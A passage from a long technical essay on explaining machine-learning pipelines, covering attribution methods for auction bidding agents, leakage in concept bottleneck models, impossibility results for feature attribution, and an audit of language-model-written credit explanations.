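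In a catalogue of 12 ads, 11 lose every time, and the inputs that affect those 11 could all receive false credit. The mismatch is therefore a plausible cause of the poorer rankings. It can't explain the whole result, because in this example the completeness error also grows, from 0 to 0.014. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 reduces the false credit for $x_2$ to 0.003, so repeating the experiment at several temperatures would be an easy way to test this explanation.

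**The ad's value adds noise.** The bid is the ad's value times the shading factor, so a switch between ads of different values normally matters. Chrysopoulos suggests that the click rate may dominate the bid, in which case the max version loses little by ignoring changes in value. He could be right if the same few valuable ads win nearly every auction, which is possible because a few ads in the catalogue are worth far more than the rest. The max version should then usually be close to complete. Its error of up to 0.1 suggests that some switches are important, although he gives no typical bid for comparison. Counting how often the winning ad differs from the baseline's would help settle the question.

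**The agents were trained without softmax.** Softmax responds to the size of the differences between the ads' scores, while argmax depends only on their order. Nothing in training encouraged the agents to produce differences of a suitable size for softmax. Trying several temperatures would partly test this too, but a full test would require training new agents.

A further possibility, which Chrysopoulos doesn't discuss, is that the test favours the max version. It alters one input at a time, and often no single input is enough to change the winning ad. Suppose the two-ad example had eleven inputs:

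- Ad A is worth 1 and has click rate $0.6 - 0.05(x_1 + \dots + x_{10})$.
- Ad B is worth 2 and has click rate $0.25 + 0.01x_{11}$.

The bidding rule stays the same. When all the inputs go from 0 to 1, the agent switches from ad A to ad B and the bid rises from 0.60 to 0.86. The next table compares the test's results with those of integrated gradients on the max version and with the smoothed credits, which include the jump.

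| | Each of $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ | $x_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in bid when set back to 0 alone | 0 | 0.010 |
| Max version | −0.005 | 0.008 |
| Smoothed credits | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Setting any one of the first ten inputs back to 0 leaves ad B well ahead, so the test shows no effect for that input and ranks $x_{11}$ first. The max version also ranks $x_{11}$ first. The smoothed credits are complete and rank $x_{11}$ last, because the first ten inputs together caused the switch. The complete explanation would therefore score worse on this test, even though it is the only one that accounts for the higher bid.

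This example shows that the max version's better score isn't enough reason to prefer it for explaining a single bid, especially if the agent changed ads, although it doesn't prove that the same thing happened in AuctionGym. Chrysopoulos warns that DeepLIFT's success with combined explanations doesn't show how well it explains individual ones.

### Black-box results from the same project

Two other students on Chrysopoulos's project with Amazon ran black-box methods on their agents, though he did not run one on his. Jain used LIME on the original bidding agent, with 5,000 altered copies of each case. Explaining 200 cases took about 320 seconds, or 1.6 seconds per case, and the time hardly changed between 4 and 20 visible inputs. Chrysopoulos's DeepLIFT runs took less than a hundredth of a second per case. Jain and Chrysopoulos may have used different machines, but a gap of nearly 200 times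 is too large to attribute to hardware alone.

Jain also trained decision trees and random forests to imitate the whole agent, which doesn't require merging anything. With four visible inputs and four bidders per auction, the random forest reproduced 91% of the variation in the bids. With 20 inputs, it reproduced only 65%, and a single decision tree reproduced 42%. An explanation of such an imitation can easily miss much of what the real agent does.

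To check the explanations, Jain multiplied the four inputs by 1, 1, 3 and 0 before training the agents. LIME and both tree methods correctly ranked the third input first and found that the fourth had no effect. Doubling each input in turn gave matching results.

When Jain made some multipliers negative, the explanations still showed those inputs pushing the bid in the same direction. Jain took this as a sign that the agent is more complex than a linear model. There is a simpler explanation if the agents saw the inputs after the multiplication, as the description suggests. Changing the sign of a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative doesn't change its distribution or the simulator's click-rate weights. The relation between the input and the bid should therefore stay the same, even for a linear agent.

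Chen applied two Shapley estimators, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, to AuctionGym bidders. Because the bidders had only four or eight inputs, Chen could calculate the exact Shapley values and measure the estimators' errors against them. Chrysopoulos's gradient explanations had no such check. Chen concluded that permutation sampling is a feasible way to find which inputs matter to a bidding policy.

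The three theses used different training settings and different scores, so their results don't show how much merging reduces accuracy. A direct comparison would be easy on a small agent. With four visible inputs there are only 16 combinations per baseline, so the analyst could compute the exact Shapley values for individual bids and compare the max and softmax versions with them.

Until somebody does this, Chrysopoulos's findings are best treated as preliminary. They come from a master's thesis that wasn't peer reviewed. He used one simulator with artificial data and reports no significance tests. His networks are also shallow, which he believes may be why DeepLIFT's shortcut worked so well. The timings will probably hold for other small merged models, but the comparison of max and softmax needs repeating on other pipelines.

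### Later work on explaining auction models

No later study appears to have explained AuctionGym's bidders as merged models. *DynamAuction* (2026) lists AuctionGym among the environments suited to research on learning to bid, and introduces a new simulator in which past wins change the value of later opportunities. An explanation of a bid in the new simulator might have to cover earlier auctions as well as the current context.

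The closest recent work, *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concerns the auctioneer's side. It examines CITransNet, a network that determines who wins each item and what each bidder pays. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each bidder-item pair, the autoencoder turns 64 internal numbers into at most 32 active features out of 512.

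Kong and colleagues then link each feature to an economic quantity, such as revenue or a bidder's profit. They test the link by setting the feature to 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 times its normal strength and checking whether the quantity keeps moving in the predicted direction. An analyst could test a merged bidding agent in a similar way, by varying the click rate at the interface while holding the ad's value fixed. This would show whether the click rate dominates the bid, as Chrysopoulos suggested.

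*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) studies bidding agents based on small reasoning models. The agent sees an item's value $v$ and a short list of possible bids $b$, each with an estimated chance of winning $\hat{p}(b)$, and must choose the bid with the highest expected profit, $\hat{p}(b)(v-b)$. The researchers can divide the lost profit among the agent's reasoning, its stated answer and the procedure that extracts the bid from that answer only because a calculator can find the correct bid exactly. This division is closer to identifying which stage failed than to giving credit to inputs.

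## Whether the merged model should be retrained as a whole

Merging with frozen weights leaves the pipeline's decisions unchanged. An engineer can also unfreeze the weights, train all the stages together on the final goal (such as the bidder's profit), and deploy the result. This may produce a better system, but it's a poor way to explain the existing one.

The main benefit of retraining for explanation is that the deployed model can itself be differentiable. If the deployed agent sets its bids with softmax, the explanation no longer has to substitute softmax for argmax. In the two-ad example, an agent deployed with softmax at a temperature of 1 would bid 0.63 at the baseline and 0.82 at the input, so the credits of 0.03 and 0.16 would fully account for the rise. Accuracy may improve too, because each stage can learn to compensate for the others' errors.

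At the input, the softmax agent bids on a blend of 57% ad B and 43% ad A, but it can still show only one ad, so an explanation of which ad it showed has to account for a jump from one ad to the other.

The retrained agent is also a different system, so explaining it doesn't explain why the old agent bid 1.0. For example, a bank that retrains its loan pipeline in June needs the old weights to explain why it refused a loan in May.

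Interface values may lose their meaning as well. The number $p$ is a click rate because stage one learned to predict clicks. If both stages train only on profit, stage one could pass on twice the click rate and stage two could halve its weight on that number. Every bid would stay the same, so measuring profit would not reveal the change.

Joint training can cause a subtler problem when stage two lacks information it could use. Suppose rivals bid more when $x_1$ is 1, so that the most profitable bids are 0.5 at $(0,1)$ and 0.6 at $(1,1)$. Ad B wins with a click rate of 0.40 in both cases, so a separately trained policy network has to make the same bid in both. After joint training, stage one could pass on 0.40 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, and stage two could learn to respond with the right bids. The click-rate estimate would still look accurate, but an analyst reading the credit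 at the interface would conclude that a 0.01 rise in the click rate had raised the bid by 0.1, when the real reason was that rivals bid more. Attributions to the raw inputs would still correctly credit $x_1$.

### Early proposals for retraining whole pipelines

Yu, Amizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Making Classical Machine Learning Pipelines Differentiable*, translated trained pipelines into neural networks and then trained all the parts together. For a step defined by a formula, such as a linear model, they copied the formula and its trained parameters. They turned category encodings into lookup tables that training can adjust. They left steps such as filling in missing data unchanged, which worked because these steps came first and no gradient had to pass through them.

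Decision trees needed more work. A tree asks whether input $x_i$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and the translation replaces the yes-or-no answer with the logistic function $\sigma(x_i - \theta)$. A case reaches a leaf only if all $C$ tests on the way to it give the required answers. If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$ measure how far each answer agrees with the required one, from 0 to 1, the leaf's activation is

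$$\ell = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{C} \mu_j - C + 0.5\Big)$$

The network's output is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf's activation.

As written, this formula only roughly reproduces a tree. For a leaf behind two tests, the activation is 0.62 when both answers match the path to the leaf and 0.38 when only one does, whereas the tree would give 1 and 0. Multiplying the terms inside $\sigma$ by a large constant would bring these values closer to the tree's but also shrink the gradients away from the thresholds.

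The main experiments used ensembles of trees on three datasets: 310,000 loan records (Credit), 21 million flights for predicting delays (Flight), and 46 million online ads for predicting clicks (Criteo). Yu and colleagues compared four levels of retraining, each letting more of the translated trees change than the last. The table gives the AUC when training started from the original pipeline's parameters.

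| What training could change | Credit | Flight | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original pipeline) | 0.792 | 0.745 | 0.776 |
| Leaf values | 0.795 | 0.747 | 0.783 |
| Also the thresholds | 0.773 | 0.724 | 0.757 |
| Also the inputs used in each test | 0.619 | 0.782 | 0.804 |
| Also how tests combine into leaves | 0.618 | 0.770 | 0.804 |

Adjusting the leaf values improved results slightly on all three datasets, but adjusting the thresholds as well made all three worse than the original pipeline's. The last two levels did well on the large datasets but badly on Credit, where the network had over three million adjustable parameters and only 250,000 training records. Yu and colleagues describe the fall from 0.79 to 0.62 as slight overfitting, which understates it.

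Another test used a pipeline of several distinct models, in which one step compresses the inputs, trees process the result, and a linear classifier makes the prediction. Retraining raised its AUC from 0.699 to 0.728 on Flight and from 0.764 to 0.790 on Criteo. However, an ordinary neural network of similar size reached 0.722 and 0.779, so more than half of each gain was possible without translating the pipeline.

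The trees with the larger gains were also harder to read. At the last two levels, a test on one input can become a test on a weighted sum of all the inputs, so nobody can read the retrained tree as a list of simple rules.

In *DiffML*, Hilprecht, Hammacher and colleagues (2022) proposed extending joint training to data preparation. The main obstacle is that the choice between methods, such as ways of filling in missing values, is discrete. Learned cleaning methods are another obstacle because they have their own objectives, which may conflict with the final model's accuracy. Decision trees also pose a problem, though translating them into network layers may help.

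DiffML uses a weighted mixture of data-cleaning methods, which avoids having to choose one. If one method fills in an applicant's missing income as 30,000 and another as 50,000, equal weights give the model 40,000, and training adjusts the weights. Hilprecht and colleagues tested this on three datasets in which a tenth of the values were missing, outliers or misspelled. On each dataset, the mixture's error was close to that of the best single method, and the researchers had to train only one pipeline instead of one per method. The learned weights show which methods mattered, but the model may receive a value that no method produced.

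These papers are early proposals, and neither tests explanations of the retrained pipelines. Some designers of auctions and driving systems now train the whole system together from the start, so there may be no separately trained version to compare it with.

### What joint training does to the meaning of interface values

Research on *concept bottleneck models* provides direct evidence about the meaning of interface values. These models first predict concepts that people have named, such as a bone spur in an x-ray, and then make the final decision from those predictions alone. The concept scores are therefore interface values whose intended meanings are known.

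Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train them:

- *Independent training* teaches stage two from the true concepts, although it will receive predicted ones in use.
- *Sequential training* trains stage one first and then teaches stage two from stage one's predictions, as in the bidding agent.
- *Joint training* adjusts both stages together to minimise the error of the final prediction plus $\lambda$ times the error of the concepts.

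When $\lambda$ is small, training can make stage one's concept predictions less accurate if that improves the final prediction. The researchers tested the three methods on grading arthritis in knee x-rays with 10 concepts and on identifying 200 bird species with 112 concepts.

| Training | X-rays: typical error in grade (0 to 3) | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
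| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concept training | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Joint training improved accuracy on the birds but made no difference on the x-rays. It also lowered the error of the concept predictions for the birds from 3.4% to 3.1%, so by this measure the concepts had kept their meaning.

A better test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and rerun stage two. This should reduce the error if stage two uses each score as a measure of the concept it is labeled with. On the x-rays, independently trained models had the lowest error when all the concepts were correct. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error, because stage two had learned to rely on something in the scores other than the labeled concepts.

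Researchers call this *leakage*. It can happen because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the task is to predict whether at least one of two concepts is present. When the first concept is absent, stage one could give it a score of 0.1 if the second is also absent and 0.4 if the second is present. Both scores fall below 0.5, so they correctly count as "absent". But stage two can get the right answer from the first score alone, by checking whether it is above 0.25.

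*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) limited models to one concept at a time. The jointly trained models had far lower errors than a model given that concept's true value, so their concept scores must have carried extra information about the answer. Independently and sequentially trained models performed about as well as the model given the true value.

Separate training doesn't rule out leakage, however. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that concept scores in a sequentially trained model can encode how the raw data are distributed, which stage two can then use. A bank that buys a credit score could face the same problem if the score reflects something besides credit risk. Joint training adds an incentive to store such information in the scores.

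### Measuring leakage, and whether it matters

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and its true value $c_i$ reveal about the final label $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is how much knowing the concept reduces it. A positive score means that the prediction contains more information about the label than the true concept does. A similar score measures information about other concepts.

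Serious leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two joint models that both predicted the concepts and the label with an accuracy of 1.000. When given the true concepts, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ did as well as a stage two trained on true concepts, but the model with $\lambda = 0.01$ was 67 percentage points less accurate. This test can detect leakage but can't rule it out, because a model that does well with the true concepts may still leak.

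Increasing $\lambda$ reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and values above about 10 often interfered with learning the task. A more reliable remedy is to train the stages independently and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. But that reintroduces a discrete decision between the stages, and with it the gradient problem that retraining was meant to solve.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, with one training run each. Three had average scores of 0.05 to 0.11, while the fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An explanation based on the fourth model's concepts would describe numbers that the model doesn't use to make its decision.

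*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Named concepts rarely cover everything a task requires, and a model that can't use anything else will be less accurate. The paper proposes training the model to predict well even when someone supplies all the true concepts. According to the paper, such models can benefit from leakage while remaining accurate and responding properly to corrections.

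This defence of leakage is reasonable for a model that people need to correct, but less convincing for explanations. The bidding agent that signals competition by sending 0.41 instead of 0.40 could pass the proposed test, since it would make a sensible bid of 0.5 if someone supplied the true click rate, but the interface credit would still be wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions. But if information is missing, it is safer to pass it through a separate, labelled interface value than to hide it in the click rate.

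If both stages of a bidding agent are trained on profit, the obvious precaution is to also keep training stage one on clicks. In AuctionGym, a researcher could then replace the estimated click rates with the simulator's true ones and see whether profits fall. The researcher could also check whether joint training improves profits at all, because *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that agents with jointly and sequentially trained concept stages earned comparable rewards in a cooperative cooking game.

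### Systems trained as one still need explaining

CITransNet, the auction network that Kong and colleagues audited, computes allocations and payments from the same internal numbers. No named interface value, such as "click rate", connects the two decisions, so the auditors had to find meaningful quantities inside the trained network.

The sparse autoencoder preserved the network's behaviour well. Replacing the network's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstructions changed total payments by only 0.0005 per auction on average, with each item worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder. But only 165 of the autoencoder's 512 features consistently moved an economic outcome in the predicted direction. A language model wrote a description of when each feature is active, and another run of the model used these descriptions to predict activity in new auctions, half of which were active cases.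 It found 67% of the active cases, and 63% of its "active" predictions were correct. The descriptions therefore predicted activity better than guessing, but much less reliably than a label should.

The audit did produce some useful diagnoses. In an auction with almost no revenue, the active features pointed to a failure to sell rather than to low prices. Payments already took nearly all the value of the little that was sold, so higher prices would not have helped.

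In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explained three driving planners that turn images from six cameras into a planned path. Their method divides the images into small regions and searches for those that matter most to the path. If a set of regions is good, the planner produces nearly the same path when it sees only those regions and a very different path when they are hidden.

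The search hides regions and reruns the planner, so it treats the system as a black box. It took 174 to 1,270 seconds per case, depending on the planner, which is far too slow for use while driving. Training a system as a whole therefore doesn't by itself make its explanations fast. Yang and colleagues suggest gradient-based methods as future work.

Yang and colleagues could still use the explanations to predict which planned paths would hit an obstacle in the recorded scene, by measuring how concentrated the important regions were across the images. The AUC was about 0.77 for each planner, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for predictions based on the number and layout of visible objects. Results were similar on scenes not used to fit the predictor. An engineer could use these scores to choose which paths to review, but would need another method to find the part of the planner that caused the error.

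## How to tell which explanation is right

The bid in the two-ad example rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and the approaches described so far divide that rise in four different ways.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the merged model | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | How much did each input move the bid while the same ad kept winning? |
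| Smoothed choice | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 | How much did each input move the bid along the straight path, including the switch of ads? |
| Credit passing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | How much did each input change the interface values, converted into bid units at an average rate? |
| Shapley values | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.50 | How much does the bid change, on average over both orders, when the input goes from baseline to actual value? |

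Completeness rules out only the merged gradients. The other three methods all account for the full 0.50, but they differ on whether $x_1$ raised the bid, lowered it or did nothing.

The sign differs because, on the straight path, a higher $x_1$ delays the switch to the more valuable ad. Ad B starts winning when $x_2$ reaches 0.40, but it would have started winning at 0.33 if $x_1$ had stayed at 0. Shapley values don't reflect the delay because they use only the four corners, the combinations of baseline and actual values. At the corners, $x_1$ never changes the winner and can only raise the bid for ad A.

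An advertiser could also ask what would happen if $x_1$ changed from its present value. A small change would have no effect, because ad A has already lost. Raising $x_1$ above 4 would make ad A win and cut the bid from 1.0 to about 0.7. All of these answers correctly describe the same function, so we can check an explanation only if we know which question it is meant to answer.

### Tests that reset inputs

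Chrysopoulos distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, whether people find it acceptable, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it describes the model. The two can conflict. For example, a negative credit for $x_1$ looks odd to anyone who sees only the four corner bids, but it is right for the path. Asking people whether an explanation seems sensible can't show that it is faithful.

Ablation and other reset tests are the usual checks on faithfulness. In the two-ad example, resetting $x_1$ to 0 doesn't change the bid, while resetting $x_2$ changes it by 0.45. All four methods rank $x_2$ first, so they all get a perfect score on a test that compares rankings, even though the merged gradients miss 60% of the rise.

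A test could compare amounts instead, but the result would depend on where the resets start. For the two inputs, the amounts are 0 and 0.45 when each is removed from the actual case, and 0.05 and 0.50 when each is added to the baseline case. With only two inputs, each Shapley value is the average of that input's two amounts, so a test that uses both kinds of reset favours Shapley values by construction. A test that tracked the bid along the straight path would likewise favour the smoothed credits.

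The replacement value matters too. Chrysopoulos notes that a test can set an input to zero or multiply it by a constant. Zero is a strange value for something like an applicant's age, and multiplication leaves an input of zero unchanged, however important that input is.

Resetting one input at a time also misses inputs that act together, like the ten that made the agent switch ads in the earlier example with eleven inputs. Resetting all ten at once lowers the bid by 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the eleventh input, so testing groups would find what the single resets missed. Choosing the groups is difficult, though, because eleven inputs form 2,047 of them.

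### Inputs that could not occur

Chrysopoulos perturbed only one input at a time to avoid cases unlike those the agent had trained on. But when inputs depend on one another, changing just one can still create an impossible case. The loan data that Pratama and Tseng used include an applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan as a share of income. One applicant earned $92,000 and asked to borrow the same amount, so the share was 1. If an analyst halves the income and leaves the rest alone, the loan is twice the income but the recorded share is still 1. The pipeline will return a probability of default, but it was not trained on any such case.

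When an explanation method queries the model about impossible applicants, a change in the output may reflect erratic behaviour on those applicants rather than the importance of income. Pratama and Tseng also cite research showing that a dishonest developer can exploit such queries to fool both SHAP and LIME.

Conditional fill-ins avoid impossible situations. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) mainly use them in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They argue that if an analyst gives a policy an impossible situation, nobody can interpret the change in its behaviour.

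Beechey and colleagues' own example shows a drawback of the conditional version, which can give credit to an input the model ignores. A self-driving car follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances printed beside them. It passes only two signs, one pointing right with a distance of 10 miles and one pointing left with a distance of 2 miles. Either part of a sign is enough to identify the other, so the conditional version gives the arrow and the distance equal credit, 0.25 each, for the right turn at the first sign. An independent fill-in would give the distance no credit. Beechey and colleagues reply that inputs with no influence are rare, because trained networks usually use every input to some degree.

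The independent version still seems better for auditing a deployed pipeline, but the analyst should check how many of the invented cases are impossible. The analyst could also change together inputs that are linked, such as income and loan share.

### Known ground truth and agreement with the original

Chrysopoulos could check explanations of the click-rate model against AuctionGym's true click-rate weights, but he points out that the bid has no such ground truth. The check also requires a separate comparison for every ad, so the work grows with the catalogue. In the two-ad example, it couldn't distinguish between the four methods because they all use the same click-rate formulas.

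Knowing every formula in the pipeline doesn't show which explanation is right either. The two-ad example has no hidden parts, yet both −0.04 and 0.025 can still be defended as the credit for $x_1$. Ground truth is more useful for catching clear mistakes. A researcher can add an input that the pipeline never reads and check that its credit is zero, or plant a fault and see whether the explanation reveals it, as Chen and colleagues did by recording weights in pounds.

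The merged model must also match the original pipeline's outputs, but a match doesn't show that an explanation computed from the merged model is right. For example, the merged two-ad agent reproduces every bid exactly, and its gradients still leave out 0.30 of the rise.

Chrysopoulos compares the merged explanations with the results of resetting the original agent's inputs one at a time. This can expose errors introduced by merging, but it has the same weaknesses as any other test that resets inputs individually.

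### How the baseline creates disagreement

Suppose the analyst explains the bid at $(1,1)$ relative to $(0.6, 0.6)$ instead of $(0,0)$. At the new baseline, ad B already wins and the bid is 0.88. All four methods now give 0 to $x_1$ and 0.12 to $x_2$.

The methods agree because ad B wins at the baseline, at the input and at every combination in between, and the bid is a straight-line function of the inputs as long as ad B wins. In this example, the methods therefore disagree only because of the switch of ads. An analyst could run the same check on a real pipeline. If several methods agree when the baseline cases led to the same ad and disagree when they didn't, the hard choice between ads is probably the cause.

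The nearby baseline, $(0.6, 0.6)$, isn't necessarily better. An advertiser can't use it to find out why the agent chose ad B, because the agent would have chosen ad B there too. Typical past auctions are the right comparison for explaining why a bid was higher than usual, while past auctions in which the agent chose ad B are the right comparison for explaining why it was high for ad B. Chrysopoulos considers the mean context the most reasonable baseline for his simulator, but a single average case can't serve both purposes.

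### What complete attributions cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a user who sees only the attributions may do no better than guessing when predicting how the output responds to a small change in one input. For example, a positive attribution for income may not show whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. People often make this mistake, assuming that raising an input with a positive attribution would raise the output.

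The main theorem has these premises:

- The method is complete.
- The method is *linear*, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
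- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The user has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

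$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 0.5 at an input of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5. Between those two inputs, the output could rise steadily to 0.5, or it could rise to 0.8 and then fall back. The attribution is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether raising the input slightly would raise the output, as in the first case, or lower it, as in the second. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because a model can be a sum of such functions.

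Attributions can mislead even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues take the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. For a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope have different signs 25% to 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. One task was to say whether raising or lowering an input by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. The other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to random.

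The baseline again made a difference. Integrated gradients generally worked worse when the baseline set every input to its mean than when it set every input to its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a user can't know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires a test to work for every model in a large class, and trained models might be better behaved than the worst case. The experiments weaken this objection, at least for small networks and the two tasks chosen.

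A better reply is that completeness serves a different purpose, which is to divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output. The theorem shows that a user can't use this division to decide what to change, but it doesn't show that the division is wrong. The Shapley value of 0.025 for $x_1$ is correct as an average over the corners, but an advertiser who raised $x_1$ slightly to get a higher bid would not get one.

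The plain gradient is the right tool for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is a perfect answer to the sensitivity question if the neighbourhood is small enough. At $(1,1)$ the merged two-ad model has slopes of 0 and 0.3, which are exactly what the advertiser needs. So merging is more useful for measuring sensitivity than for explaining the rise from the baseline.

Credit passing is complete but not always linear, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Suppose stage one computes $e^{x_1 + x_2}$ and stage two takes the logarithm, so the pipeline returns $x_1 + x_2$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,2)$, credit passing gives 1.13 and 1.87, whereas a linear and complete method must give 1 and 2. Being nonlinear doesn't make credit passing any better at predicting the effect of a change.

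*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) replies with its own impossibility result. It argues that the failure of standard attributions on complicated models is unsurprising, and proves that they also fail on extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. It also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but they do suggest querying the model repeatedly near the input.

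They calculate how many queries this takes if the output can't change faster than a rate $L$. To detect whether an input can move the output by $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, a user who tries $n$ random values of that input succeeds with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a 92% chance of success. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. With ten inputs, a 90% chance of success takes roughly 20,000 queries.

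A pipeline with a hard choice violates the assumption behind this guarantee, because its output can jump. A different ad could win in a range of inputs so narrow that random queries miss it. Gradients can also be unreliable there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which change continuously with the input can be misleading near a decision boundary. When two ads are nearly tied, an analyst should therefore search for the inputs where they tie, as the method for crediting jumps does.

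### Explaining an action and explaining its results

For an agent that learns by trial and error, the analyst also has to decide whether to explain what the agent did or how well it performed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent at a junction where both turns are equally good. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign explains which way the agent turns but has no effect on how well it performs.

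Their 2025 paper adds a third target, predictions of how well the agent will do. The self-driving car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching its destination. At the first sign, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign has no effect on the result. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Its expected score is 9 if it follows the arrow and 4 if it guesses, so for an agent that uses only the arrow, the arrow is credited with 5 points. The first sign can still affect a prediction. Seeing "10 miles" there lowers an observer's estimate of the score from 8.5 to 8, although the car would have scored 8 from there in any case.

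Applying SHAP to an agent's estimate of its future score can fail to explain its performance, though earlier researchers often used it for that purpose. Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this with noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the estimate is zero in every position and every square gets zero credit, even in a position where the opponent has two in a row and the player will lose unless it blocks. Their explanation of performance gives the opponent's two squares the most credit in that position.

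The two-ad bidder shows how much the answers can differ for a pipeline. For the opportunity at $(1,1)$, suppose the estimated click rates are right and the agent always wins the auction and pays its bid. The table shows what happens if the agent sees only some of the inputs and assumes the baseline value for the rest.

| Inputs the agent sees | Chosen ad | Bid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
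| Neither | A | 0.50 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | A | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| $x_2$ | B | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Both | B | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The Shapley values for the profit are −0.025 for $x_1$ and −0.175 for $x_2$. Seeing $x_2$ led the agent to an ad worth 0.3 more, but it also raised the bid by 0.475. Although $x_2$ reduced the profit most, an advertiser who saw only the explanation of the bid might conclude that it was the agent's most valuable information.

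A test of an explanation has to measure the same quantity that the explanation is about. Chrysopoulos measured changes in the bid, so his results apply to explanations of an agent's actions but do not show which inputs help it earn money. For continuous actions such as bids, Beechey and colleagues propose explaining the average action in a given situation, but they give no worked example.

### An audit of written explanations

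Few people affected by a decision will read a list of attributions, so some developers have a language model turn the numbers into prose. Pratama and Tseng did this for credit decisions in a study of August 2026. They wrapped the whole stacked ensemble in a single function and treated it as a black box. They explained 100 test cases with permutation sampling, using 200 past applicants as baselines, and 50 with LIME. They then rescaled and averaged the two sets of scores and gave the four largest for each applicant to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023. In the prompt, they stated whether each factor raised or lowered the risk and asked for two or three sentences.

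Information was already being lost before Phi-2 generated any text. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but only one of their top three. LIME ranked outright home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The rank correlation on the eight shared inputs was 0.43, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few inputs. Some disagreement is expected, because SHAP compares an applicant with past applicants and LIME fits the model's behaviour near that applicant. The two methods were also run on different numbers of test cases, which may have added to the disagreement. Averaging their scores produces a ranking that measures neither the comparison with past applicants nor the model's behaviour near this one.

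The direction of an effect also varied between applicants. Income's effect went in its more common direction in only 53% of cases, and the effect of the loan's share of income did so in 79%. This variation could be correct, since extra income may matter differently for large and small loans, but impossible combinations of income and loan share could also have contributed to it. Passing on only four factors discarded more than a quarter of the total attribution, on average.

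Some information was also lost before the pipeline began. A previous default ranked sixteenth of the 17 inputs because the ensemble used the lender's loan grade, which already reflects the applicant's credit history. The grade is itself an interface value from an earlier stage. An explanation that stops at the grade can describe the ensemble accurately but omit that an old default counted against the applicant.

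Pratama and Tseng then checked one written explanation against the scores behind it. They asked whether it named only factors that had been supplied, gave the right direction for each, and mentioned the largest one. The applicant was the 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The ensemble estimated a 94% probability of default.

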